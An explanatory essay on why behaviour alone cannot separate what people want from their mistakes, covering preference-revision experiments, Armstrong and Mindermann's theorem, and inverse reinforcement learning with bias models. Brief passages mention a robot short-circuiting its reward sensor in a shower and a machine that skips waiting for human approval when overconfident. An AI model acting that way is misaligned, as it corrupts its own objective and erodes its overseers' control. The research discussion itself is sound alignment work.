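| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, when people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they favored the rule about four times in five. When the rule was the opposite of a standard one, they favored it only about a third of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, but warned that the lotteries they used were not a representative sample.

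The warning also applies to the 47%. The last of the six rules accounted for 194 of the 468 conflicts because the experiment contained more questions about it and people broke it often. If we weight the six rules equally, the share rises to 57%. The rate at which people correct themselves therefore depends on the particular rule and question.

People left 37% of conflicts alone. They may have decided that the rule did not apply to these lotteries, or they may just have been tired. Fatigue seems more likely, because in a version of the experiment where it cost $1 to reject a rule, participants left 33% of conflicts in place the first time they met a conflict with a given rule and 65% the last time.

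Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data and found a larger problem. The 2022 analysis treated every conflict as independent, although some participants contributed many. When they corrected for this and examined each rule separately, people sided with the standard rule clearly more often than with its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the rule about picking A from a larger or a smaller set.

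This matters most for the rule about mixing bets, which is closely related to Savage's principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested that rule online with 500 people. When participants' choices conflicted with the rule, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, and they changed choices to fit the opposite rule at the same rate. Many of them may have been deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. If people changed their choices because of insight, we would expect careful reasoners to do so more often.

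The reanalysis seems too harsh on the rule about repeated questions. Participants revised their choices to follow this rule in 79% of conflicts, the highest rate for any rule. The comparison failed because hardly anyone had accepted the opposite rule, which left only seven conflicts to compare with. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that a difference is hard to detect with so few conflicts.

They also ran a new online experiment with 451 people in the United States that tested only the rule about larger and smaller sets. Participants who had accepted and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The direction matches the original result, but the rate is far below 78%. Participants may not have understood the task well, since 51% accepted the opposite rule, under which someone who picks A from three options must reject it when one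 of the others is removed. Attentive people might therefore correct more than 21% of their violations.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct some violations and not others because the rules differ in difficulty. Three of the six rules involve mixing one lottery with another, and people may fail to see that they have broken such a rule even when someone points it out. Another possibility, which the argument experiments support, is that people understand the rule about mixing but disagree with it. An investigator would want to treat these cases differently, but in both the person leaves her choices unchanged.

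### Reconsidering a retirement plan

The highest rates of correction come from an experiment that broke the theory into smaller steps. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for their retirement. Each student saw the same investments in seven formats. For instance, one format showed a full tree of decisions at ages 35 and 50, and another showed only the final odds and amounts. Each change of format was simple enough for a student to judge whether it should affect their choices.

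When a student chose differently in two formats, the researchers showed both choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both or to choose differently. They also asked this about some pairs that already agreed, to see how often people would change an answer just because someone had asked about it. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised their choices 46.0% of the time when the choices conflicted and 1.9% of the time when they already agreed.

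By the end of the second session, the share of possible inconsistencies between formats had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%, and the share of possible circular choices from 38.1% to 5.3%. The drop in circular choices is partly due to the method, because students could resolve a circle by putting the options in order, and an ordered list can't be circular. But they were free to decline, so the drop still shows that most of them were willing to rank the options once they saw the conflict.

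One kind of inconsistency did not decline at all. Students chose differently when the screen also showed, in grey, outcomes that had been possible earlier but had not happened. Under standard theory, these outcomes should not affect the choice. But someone who has narrowly missed a fortune may reasonably feel differently about a modest income than someone who never had the chance, and the students seem to have endorsed that difference.

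### Settled preferences or constructed ones

One explanation is that people have settled preferences but express them with error, and correct some of those errors when they reconsider. The retirement experiment gives this view some support. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model in which each student had a fixed attitude to risk plus random error, and the variance of the error fell by 70% between the first choices and the last. They found no systematic change in the average attitude to risk, although their estimates of it were noisy. We would expect these results if reconsidering removed error without changing the underlying preference.

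The other explanation is that people often have no answer until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. This fits well with Slovic and Lichtenstein's account of pricing, and with the effect of a social security number on what people will pay for wine. It also changes what it means to revise an answer. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, held that analysing a decision by expected utility means offering an argument that compares it to a gambler's decision in a game of pure chance. The comparison may be more convincing for some decisions than for others. On this view, a student who accepts the argument and changes her investments has been persuaded, and she may have had no hidden preference for her first answer to misreport.

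Consistency after revision doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because people can construct a consistent set of answers as well as uncover one. A better test would give people different starting points and check whether their revised answers converge. Suppose the students with high and low social security numbers had reconsidered their offers for the wine. If both groups had moved to about the same price, it would be plausible that they had a price in mind all along. If each group had made its own offers consistent without moving toward the other's, the offers would still have depended on the first number the students saw. The Allais experiments come closest to such a test, and people in them moved in opposite directions depending on which argument they read.

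The answer probably varies with the subject. Maya has eaten enough cake to know whether she enjoys it. She may never have worked out how much enjoyment she would give up to eat less sugar, and in that case her answer could depend on how someone asks her.

Christiano's lookup table would contain every revision she would make, for each order of questions and each argument she might hear. If all the revisions ended with the same lunch, an investigator could reasonably use that lunch without settling whether she had discovered the preference or made it. If some ended with cake and others with salad, the investigator would have to decide which questions and arguments should count.

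### Options that a person cannot rank

Both explanations so far assume that Maya ends up with a ranking. Economists usually assume that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But suppose Maya has to choose between a job abroad and a job near her ailing father. She may find neither better and yet not regard them as equal. If she were indifferent, an extra £500 a year for the job abroad would make her choose it, whereas if her preferences are incomplete, she could still be just as torn.

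A question that forces a choice between two options hides this. If Maya picked each job half the time, the noisy-rationality formula from the previous section would give log-odds of zero, and the investigator would record the two jobs as equally good. The formula would then predict that the £500 would make her favour the job abroad.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies this point to AI systems that learn what people want from pairwise choices. Developers of language models commonly show someone two answers and ask which is better, without letting them reply that the two can't be compared. Someone forced to choose this way may pick one answer today and the other next week. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the system will then treat her as less than fully rational, even if she has made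 no mistake.

Forcing a person to choose between two options can record a wrong preference, and it could also weaken her control over a machine. In one model, the machine decides whether to act at once or let her approve the action first. If it is too sure of what she wants and also expects her to choose badly, it has less reason to wait for her approval. One proposed remedy is to let the model of her preferences leave some pairs of options unranked.

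Indifference, inattention and a taste for variety can all make someone alternate between two options, and it is hard to tell from choices alone which is the cause. Nielsen and Rehbeck say that their experiment could not identify indifference or a wish to randomise, so some of the violations they recorded may have come from people who did not mind which lottery they got. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would help, but some would use it to avoid thinking.

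Incomplete preferences could also explain Maya's lunches. If she can't rank cake against salad, something else has to determine her choice. It might be her plans for the week when she chooses in the morning, and the sight of the tray when she chooses at noon. She might then see nothing to correct if she were shown both sets of choices.

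## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Maya has something to correct only if some of her lunches were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an investigator can't use Christiano's lookup table alone to determine which lunches, if any, were mistakes, even with unlimited computing power. The investigator also needs an assumption that the table can't supply.

More observation does not help the investigator here. Maya's full policy already covers every environment she could face, but the investigator does not know how well she acts in any of them. More observation helped Amin and Singh's experimenter because that experimenter could assume that the person acted optimally.

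### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann define a reward function as any rule that gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1, where a state can include everything that has happened so far. A planner maps every such function to a policy, so it describes how the person would act no matter what she wanted. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with a policy π, and form a decomposition of it, if p(R) = π.

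This definition does not require a planner to be good at getting reward, and the main theorem follows from that. For any policy π and any reward function R, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π, so R is compatible with π. This holds for every R, so Maya's complete behaviour is compatible with her wanting salad, cake or an empty stomach. The methods for learning from consistent choices avoided this result only by fixing the planner, or at least its general form, in advance.

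### Four accounts of Maya's lunches

A planner that ignores what Maya wants may look like a cheat. But much more ordinary planners leave the same freedom. Suppose she is noisily rational, except that her circumstances can push her towards one lunch or the other. With β set to 1,

log-odds of cake = (value of cake − value of salad) + push towards cake.

Her choices give log-odds of about 1.4 when the tray is in view and −0.8 when she orders in the morning. At least four explanations fit these choices.

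| Account | Value of cake minus value of salad | Push towards cake at the tray | Push towards cake in the morning | What a helper should order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants salad, and the sight of cake tempts her | −0.8 | 2.2 | 0 | Salad |
| She wants cake, and her own plans to eat well put pressure on her | 1.4 | 0 | −2.2 | Cake |
| She wants different lunches in the two settings | 1.4 at the tray, −0.8 in the morning | 0 | 0 | Cake at the tray, salad in the morning |
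| She doesn't mind which she eats, and follows habits | 0 | 1.4 | −0.8 | Either |

Infinitely many other accounts fit her choices. If cake is worth v more to her than salad, a push toward cake of 1.4 − v at the tray and −0.8 − v in the morning will reproduce those choices, whatever v is. The temptation and pressure accounts are equally simple, since each needs one preference and one push of size 2.2.

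A comment under the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. On one model, drinking coffee is a mistake, because she would prefer to drink less but can't wake up without it. On another, her mistake is avoiding heroin, because if she tried it she would act as though she wanted more. Each model can predict everything she does, given a suitable account of her irrationality.

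### How much a wrong guess can cost

An investigator who can't tell which account is right might look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. There is a limit to how well this can work. For any policy π that a system might follow,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where Reg is regret, the maximum on the left runs over all reward functions R, and the maximum on the right runs over all reward functions and all policies π′. Whatever the system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible.

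The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let V be the value of π under R, and let M and m be the highest and lowest values that any policy achieves under R. The regret of π under R is M − V. Under −R every value changes sign, so the best achievable value is −m, and the regret of π is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the regret of the worst policy under R, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap between M and m gives the bound.

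Suppose the lunch Maya wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. A colleague who hands her cake with probability q, and salad otherwise, has an average regret of q if she wants salad and 1 − q if she wants cake. Setting q to ½ minimises the larger of the two, and the average regret is then half the maximum whichever lunch she wants. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the same example in abstract form, with a system that alternates between two states because it doesn't know which one has the reward.

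*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already proved the bound for machines whose reward signal may be faulty. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. We can see that this signal is wrong, but if any signal may be wrong in any way, the robot has no reason to trust the reward for baking cakes over the reward for standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues did not find this surprising, because their assumptions allowed the observed reward to have no connection to the true one.

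A NeurIPS 2018 referee for Armstrong and Mindermann's paper made a similar point and advised them to put less weight on this theorem and more on simplicity. The bound also concerns only the worst case. Someone who thought Maya four times as likely to want salad as cake could always give her salad and expect to lose only 0.2 per lunch, but the investigator has no reason to assume those odds.

### Three simple pairs that nobody would accept

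When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. A planner that produces Maya's actual lunches no matter what she wants looks contrived, so we might expect Occam's razor to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million nines in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than the record itself.

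They then built three *degenerate* pairs, which reproduce a person's policy but give a useless account of what she wants. In the table, −G is the planner that, given any reward function, does what G would do if given the negative of that function.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | How to maximise the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (I, 0) | I returns Maya's policy whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Do anything at all |
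| (G, D) | G is greedy: it takes the action with the highest immediate reward | D gives 1 for whatever Maya does in each state and 0 for anything else | Copy Maya |
| (−G, −D) | −G takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −D gives −1 for whatever Maya does and 0 for anything else | Do anything except what Maya would do |

Each pair is compatible with Maya's policy. I returns it by definition. G returns it because in every state her actual choice is the only one that D rewards. −G applied to −D gives the same result as G applied to D, because the two minus signs cancel. Maya would never have made a mistake if (I, 0) or (G, D) were right, but every choice she made would have been a mistake if (−G, −D) were right.

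All three are also very simple, given her policy. Suppose we have the shortest program that produces a pair compatible with her policy. We can add a few instructions that apply the planner to the reward function, which gives her policy, and a few more that turn that policy into the pair (I, 0). The same method works for the other two pairs. The length of the added instructions doesn't depend on how complex the person is. If c is the length of the longest addition, the shortest program for each degenerate pair is at most c longer than the one for the simplest compatible pair.

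This depends on the programming language. Translating a program from one language to another lengthens it by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be enormous. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct account of Maya. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a *reasonable* one, in which building the degenerate pairs or reversing the signs of a pair adds at most c to the program's length. They leave it to intuition how small c should be.

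One referee objected that c could be large. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so a pair could then count as "among the simplest" alongside an astronomical number of others. This is a fair criticism of the formal statement, but in practice c is probably small, because finding the action with the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison in most languages.

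### The opposite of any sensible account

Banning the degenerate pairs would not solve the problem, because the trick with the minus signs works on every other pair too. If a sensible pair (p, R) is compatible with Maya's policy, then so is (−p, −R), which has the opposite reward function and differs in complexity by at most c.

On one account, Maya wants salad and the sight of cake tempts her. On the opposite account, she values cake 0.8 more than salad but tends to choose whichever lunch she wants less, and seeing the tray still pushes her 2.2 towards cake. Her log-odds of choosing cake are then −0.8 in the morning and −0.8 + 2.2 = 1.4 at the tray, the same as on the first account.

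A difference of up to c can still matter. A common way to turn Occam's razor into probabilities is to halve a theory's weight for every extra bit of program. A sensible account that is ten bits shorter than its opposite would then be about a thousand times as probable. But the opposite account could be shorter in a language with a short command for minimising and a longer one for maximising. What Maya wants for lunch shouldn't depend on the choice of language.

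Physics also has rival theories that no experiment could tell apart. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer would make the same predictions with or without believing in the angels. Two accounts of Maya can also agree on every prediction, but a helper would order salad based on one and cake based on the other.

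### The part that is only a conjecture

The results so far are theorems that hold if the language is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible decomposition, meaning one that fits human judgements about what is rational, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a search for the simplest pair would not select it. They argue for the conjecture informally, because formally defining "sensible" would solve most of the problem.

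They first argue that a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail about mistakes. It would have to specify how much an irrelevant number shifts the price Maya will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology.

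They also argue that much of this detail depends on who is judging, so it is not in the person's policy. They cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Finally, they point out that people have tried to explain human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for separating wants from mistakes.

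A serious objection is that the shortest program that produces Maya's behaviour may work by calculating what she wants and then applying her biases. The degenerate pairs would then contain that same program plus some extra code, so the sensible pair would be the simplest. Both the sensible pair and her policy would still be very complex, but only their relative complexity matters.

The best reply is that a sensible pair determines how much Maya loses by each choice, in every situation she could be in. The degenerate pairs give a trivial answer, either no loss anywhere or the same loss everywhere. A program for the sensible pair must therefore contain enough information to produce both her policy and a detailed account of her mistakes. Unless a short procedure can derive that account from the policy, the program must be longer than one for a degenerate pair.

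The same referee had called an earlier version of this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in the rebuttal convincing and raised the paper's score. The conjecture seems plausible but far from established. Nobody has found a short procedure for deriving the map, though nobody has had a complete human policy to try one on. If the conjecture is false, Occam's razor would favour the sensible pair, but by at most c over its opposite.

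### Other ways to measure simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity does not count a program's running time. This might seem to favour (G, D) unfairly, because G has to run Maya's entire policy once for every lunch on offer to find the one that D rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore considered measures that add running time to program length. The pair (I, 0) remains among the simplest, because I runs the policy only once and never uses the reward function. The other two pairs also remain among the simplest if the planner can read the reward function's code and so avoid running the policy for every lunch.

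Limiting only the reward function's complexity would not exclude (I, 0), because its reward function is as simple as possible. Limiting only the planner's complexity would not exclude the greedy pair or its negative. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but we could still build new pairs that meet this requirement by treating Maya as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

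A comment under *reward learning summary* suggests a more promising method, which scores each planner by the average reward it would earn if given a random reward function, and treats higher-scoring planners as more probable. The reasoning is that evolution favours minds that are good at getting what they want. This would make I much less probable, along with any planner that systematically seeks out what the person wants least. But a planner that never makes mistakes gets the highest score, so the method would also tend to treat Maya's slips as things she wanted. It relies on the assumption that people are usually fairly competent at pursuing their aims, rather than on simplicity. Most of us would accept that assumption, but her behaviour can't prove it.

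### Asking her, or looking inside her head

Asking Maya what she wants would not get round the theorem, because it applies to speech as much as to lunches. If her own plans put pressure on her, the same pressure could make her order salad in the morning and tell people that she wants less sugar. If she is tempted, her remark is a sincere report of what she wants, and the cake is the mistake. Believing her requires an assumption about her errors, as Shah pointed out about a similar proposal.

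It is often reasonable to assume that what people say reflects what they value, but an investigator who relies on this still has to decide how to ask. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1983 in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, so the investigator would have to choose an order.

A stronger reply is that we could look inside the person's brain, since the theorems are only about behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who calls when she could have folded. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better than Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. She would call either way. If we could look inside her brain and found that she estimated the odds from the cards, we would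 conclude that she wanted the money.

This works only if we know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob. The variables in a program written for the example have helpful names, but in a brain someone has to work out what each pattern of activity stands for. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suggested to Armstrong that even a perfect model of a brain would be no use without a function from the brain's state to its preferences and biases.

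Even knowing a machine's whole mechanism may not be enough to tell what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing a different button. We know its complete program, but the program is consistent with three descriptions of what the machine wants. It could want to press the first button until the switch overrides it, want to press the second button all along but be unable to until the switch lets it press that button, or change what it wants when someone presses the switch.

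A human brain has far more structure than this machine, and some of that structure could be good evidence. Suppose the sight of the tray made Maya reach for cake before the parts of her brain that compare options became active. That would make the temptation account much more credible, provided we assume that the comparison, rather than the reach, reflects what she wants.

### The assumptions people share

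People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. The theorems also apply to human observers, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observing behaviour. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, cover which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a small set of such assumptions, with enough data, would let an investigator infer the rest.

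It is hard to say how small the set could be. In the comments on his post about the machine with buttons, Armstrong debated this with a reader who thought obvious constraints would be enough. The reader gave the example of picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich. He argued that one such observation rules out the theory that people are trying to get the opposite of what they want, because on that theory he would have preferred to stab himself. He thought a few more tests would exclude most of the harmful reward functions.

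Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but thought that a vast number of wrong ones would remain, many simpler than the right one. In his view, by the time we had added enough constraints to exclude them all, we would have specified the right one by hand. The reader replied that each test excludes a large class of reward functions.

The reader is right that the theorem doesn't show that inference is hopeless. Armstrong himself said he wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work. But the knife example already relies on the normative assumption that someone who makes a sandwich didn't want to be stabbed. Tests like this are also least informative where people need the most help. Although everyone agrees about the knife, Maya's friends might well disagree about the cake.

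Widely shared assumptions can also be wrong, but because they are shared, researchers can write them into explicit models of error or hope that a language model has absorbed them from human writing.

### Acting only where the accounts agree

A cautious system could keep every account that fits the person's behaviour and act only when the same action is best under all of them. Without normative assumptions, it would never find such an action, because for every reward function in these accounts, another account has its negative, and the best action under one is the worst under the other. The system first has to remove the implausible accounts, and deciding which are implausible requires normative assumptions.

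Everitt and colleagues took a step of this kind in their work on faulty reward signals. They got positive results only after assuming that the signal is correct in certain known states and wrong in at most a limited number of the others. The equivalent for Maya would be to trust the choices she makes in specified circumstances, perhaps when she is rested and has plenty of time.

Once someone has removed the absurd accounts of Maya, a system can usefully be cautious by acting only on what the remaining accounts have in common. They might all imply that she would rather have lunch than go hungry, and that she doesn't want salad that has gone off. Acting on these points could help her a little and would avoid the worst errors. But the system could not choose between cake and salad, because the accounts still differ on which she wants.

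Leaving the decision to Maya is also a policy, and under it she sometimes gets the lunch she doesn't want. If the lunch she wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, letting her choose at the tray loses an average of 0.8 per lunch if she wants salad and 0.2 if she wants cake. There may still be good reasons to let her choose, such as respect for her independence, but the investigator brings those reasons to the problem rather than finding them in her behaviour.

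### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

The philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality slide from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second kind follow from the first. Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of this gap. They also put it in terms of probability. To infer a reward function from behaviour, an investigator needs to know how likely the behaviour would be if the person had that reward function:

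P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. The last term is the probability that the person has planner p, and without it the sum has no value. Her behaviour can't supply that term, because an investigator needs it before her behaviour can count as evidence about what she wants.

The comparison with Hume is loose because "Maya wants salad" is a claim about her psychology, not about what anyone ought to do. Someone who knew every fact about her, including what she wants, would not need to infer her wants but could still ask whether she ought to have salad, so Hume's gap would remain. The theorems show only that facts about behaviour are not enough, and they leave open whether facts about her brain would be. In this respect the problem is more like working out two numbers from their sum.

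The comparison is closer for mistakes. Calling Maya's cake a mistake means that she should have chosen differently by some standard, and a list of her choices doesn't contain a standard. Armstrong and Mindermann's term covers factual assumptions, such as that few people want to go hungry, which could turn out to be false. It also covers assumptions that are much closer to standards, such as that a choice made in advance deserves more weight than one made in front of the tray.

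*Reward learning summary* goes further and says that resolving such problems is closer to defining our values than to discovering them. If that is true of Maya's lunches, two investigators who adopted different standards could reach opposite conclusions about what she wants, even if neither had made a factual mistake about her.

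## Adding assumptions about human error

To supply the missing assumption about human error, machine learning researchers have written a particular bias into the model or trained a program to learn biases from data. Economists have more often looked for a rule about which choices to trust. These methods do not all lead to the same conclusion about which lunch Maya wants.

### Writing a bias into the model

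Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who may be wrong about the facts and may also be inconsistently impatient. They represented this impatience as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the person's impatience. Because the value of a reward climbs steeply just before it arrives, such a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

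Maya's lunches fit this pattern. Suppose that, compared with salad, cake gives her enjoyment worth 9.07 when she eats it, and sluggishness and regret worth −15.33 an hour later. With k set to 1 per hour, the discounted value of cake is higher than that of salad by 9.07 − 15.33/2 = 1.4 when she stands at the tray. Three hours earlier it is lower, because 9.07/4 − 15.33/5 = −0.8. With β set to 1, these differences are the log-odds that she chooses cake at each time. Without discounting, cake is worth about 6.3 less than salad, so an investigator who used this model would order salad. The same is true for any positive k, because the numbers that fit her choices always make the sluggishness and regret outweigh the enjoyment.

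Evans and colleagues wanted a computer to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They defined a range of possible people with different preferences, beliefs, impatience and amounts of randomness, and used Bayes' rule to find which of them most probably matched the observed person. Some of these people are *naive* and don't foresee their own temptation, while others are *sophisticated* and plan around it. In the test world, a person walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. A naive walker who wants to eat at the vegetarian café takes the short route past a donut shop and ends up eating there instead. A sophisticated walker with the same preferences takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

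In one set of three walks, the person ended up at a donut shop twice and at the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and could account for the café trip only as noise.

The researchers then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café. With so few judges, the true share could easily be below half, so this result mainly shows that people were divided. Another experiment is more convincing because its 120 participants had already seen the walker choose the café on earlier days. They rated temptation as the most plausible reason for a stop at the donut shop. Evans and colleagues had captured some of the assumptions people share about each other, which Armstrong and Mindermann thought an investigator would need. But this approach judges a preference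 model by whether it matches popular opinion, and Evans and colleagues listed finding a different standard as a priority for later work.

Someone else could assume a different bias that psychologists take just as seriously. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin argued that people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. Maya orders soon after breakfast, when cake doesn't appeal to her. Perhaps cake is actually worth 1.4 more to her than salad at lunchtime, but while she is full she expects it to be worth 0.8 less. This model fits her choices as well as the discounting model does, and an investigator who used it would order cake.

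A model could include both biases, but its results would then depend on how probable the investigator thought each bias was at the start. More detailed records might help. If Maya ordered cake on mornings when she had skipped breakfast, projection bias would become more plausible, although hunger might also make people easier to tempt.

An observer who knows a person's bias can learn more about her preferences than if she were perfectly rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a person could go for either of two rewards but might fall into a hole on the way. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she wants more. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the larger one, which shows her preference.

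### Which moment speaks for the person

An investigator who was certain that Maya discounts hyperbolically would still face another choice. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates it with a gym membership. Before discounting, joining is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. With k = 1, a person deciding whether to join values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she is a member, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

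Going home is a mistake according to her preferences at the start, but the right decision according to her preferences at the gym. Skalse and Abate point out that it is then ambiguous what makes one policy better than another, and that only exponential discounting never produces such reversals. They also conclude that watching people who discount in any other way generally reveals too little about their reward function to identify the best policy.

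Evans and colleagues dealt with this by treating the undiscounted values as what the person really prefers. They chose this standard themselves rather than inferring it from the walks. It seems fair to Maya, since few people would say that a headache at two o'clock matters less than one at one o'clock. It is less obviously right for someone who cares more about this year than about a year in the distant future and sees no error in that.

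### Letting a program learn the biases

A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who could explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to show the danger of assuming the wrong bias. They tried to avoid assuming one by training a neural network to act as the planner.

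Because of the impossibility theorem, the researchers still had to make assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They then also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the investigator already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

The last of these could help with Maya. Suppose the canteen sometimes offers her two identical salads, one on display and one behind the counter. We can be fairly sure she doesn't care which she gets. If she takes the one on display 90% of the time, the log-odds are 2.2, which measures how strongly the display affects her choice. Subtracting 2.2 from her log-odds of 1.4 for cake at the tray leaves −0.8, the same as in the morning. This would be good evidence that she wants salad and that the tray tempts her, provided that being on display affects her choice of cake as strongly as her choice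 of salad. This is the first assumption, which Shah and colleagues call strong because people may have different habits in different tasks.

Experimenters can sometimes set up a study so that they know what participants want. In a 2020 interview with Shah about this work, Daniel Filan described how economists do this by paying participants in lottery tickets. If people would rather win than not, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to them as one.

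The assumption that Maya is close to optimal favors a different account of her lunches, the one in which she wants salad in the morning and cake at the tray. Of the earlier accounts, this one comes closest to making her optimal because it needs no push to explain her choices. A program that made this assumption and could attribute different wants to her in the two settings would therefore tend to order whatever she already chooses.

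Shah and colleagues tested their two learning methods on simulated people, some rational and others impatient, overconfident or too cautious, who moved around small mazes with rewards in certain squares. Each program inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations, and the researchers measured how much real reward someone would collect by planning well with the inferred rewards. On average across all the simulated people, programs that assumed perfect rationality earned 67% of the possible reward, those that assumed noisy rationality earned 80%, and the two learning methods earned 86% and 90%.

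Learning the biases improved the results, but the neural networks' poor planning worsened them by more. The table gives the results for a perfectly rational demonstrator.

| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Actions it predicted correctly in new mazes | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| An exact planning calculation | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| A network trained on tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
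| A network that started close to optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| A network with neither advantage | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The program that predicted the demonstrator best was almost useless for helping it. It had learned a planner and a set of rewards that together produced the right actions, but the rewards were meaningless without that planner. Several moves in a maze are often equally good, which lowers every program's prediction accuracy, and no real person took part. Still, the result is what we would expect from Christiano's argument when programs are judged only on accuracy.

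The study recommended a compromise between fixed models of bias and pure learning. By the time of the interview, Shah had grown more sympathetic to noisy rationality as a default, because it treats better actions as more likely without ruling any action out. He still thought it would go wrong when people make systematic mistakes, because it would treat those mistakes as things the person wanted to do.

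### How far a small error can spread

Any error model will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a nearly correct one still gives a nearly correct account of what someone wants. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that it sometimes doesn't. When actions can vary continuously, they could construct, for any finite set of observed actions, a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. This person's behaviour differs from the model at precisely the actions the investigator happened to see. Hong and colleagues thought such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

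They also proved a reassuring result, which requires behaviour to respond smoothly to wants. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never turn her towards vanilla. Given a condition of this kind, with a constant c that measures how sharply behaviour depends on wants,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × gap between assumed and actual behaviour.

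To test whether this holds for real people, the researchers had 10 players steer a spacecraft to a landing pad in a game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed near-perfect play therefore gave wrong estimates of where they were trying to land. The estimates improved steadily as the researchers replaced that assumption, step by step, with a model of how the players actually flew.

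Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, were much more pessimistic. They objected that Hong and colleagues had measured error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, which can be tiny even when the functions rank everything in opposite orders. They instead compared how the two functions rank policies, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to a maximum of 1. By this measure, an investigator who is even slightly wrong about a person's discount factor, or about how actions lead to outcomes, has no guarantee that the error will stay below 0.5.

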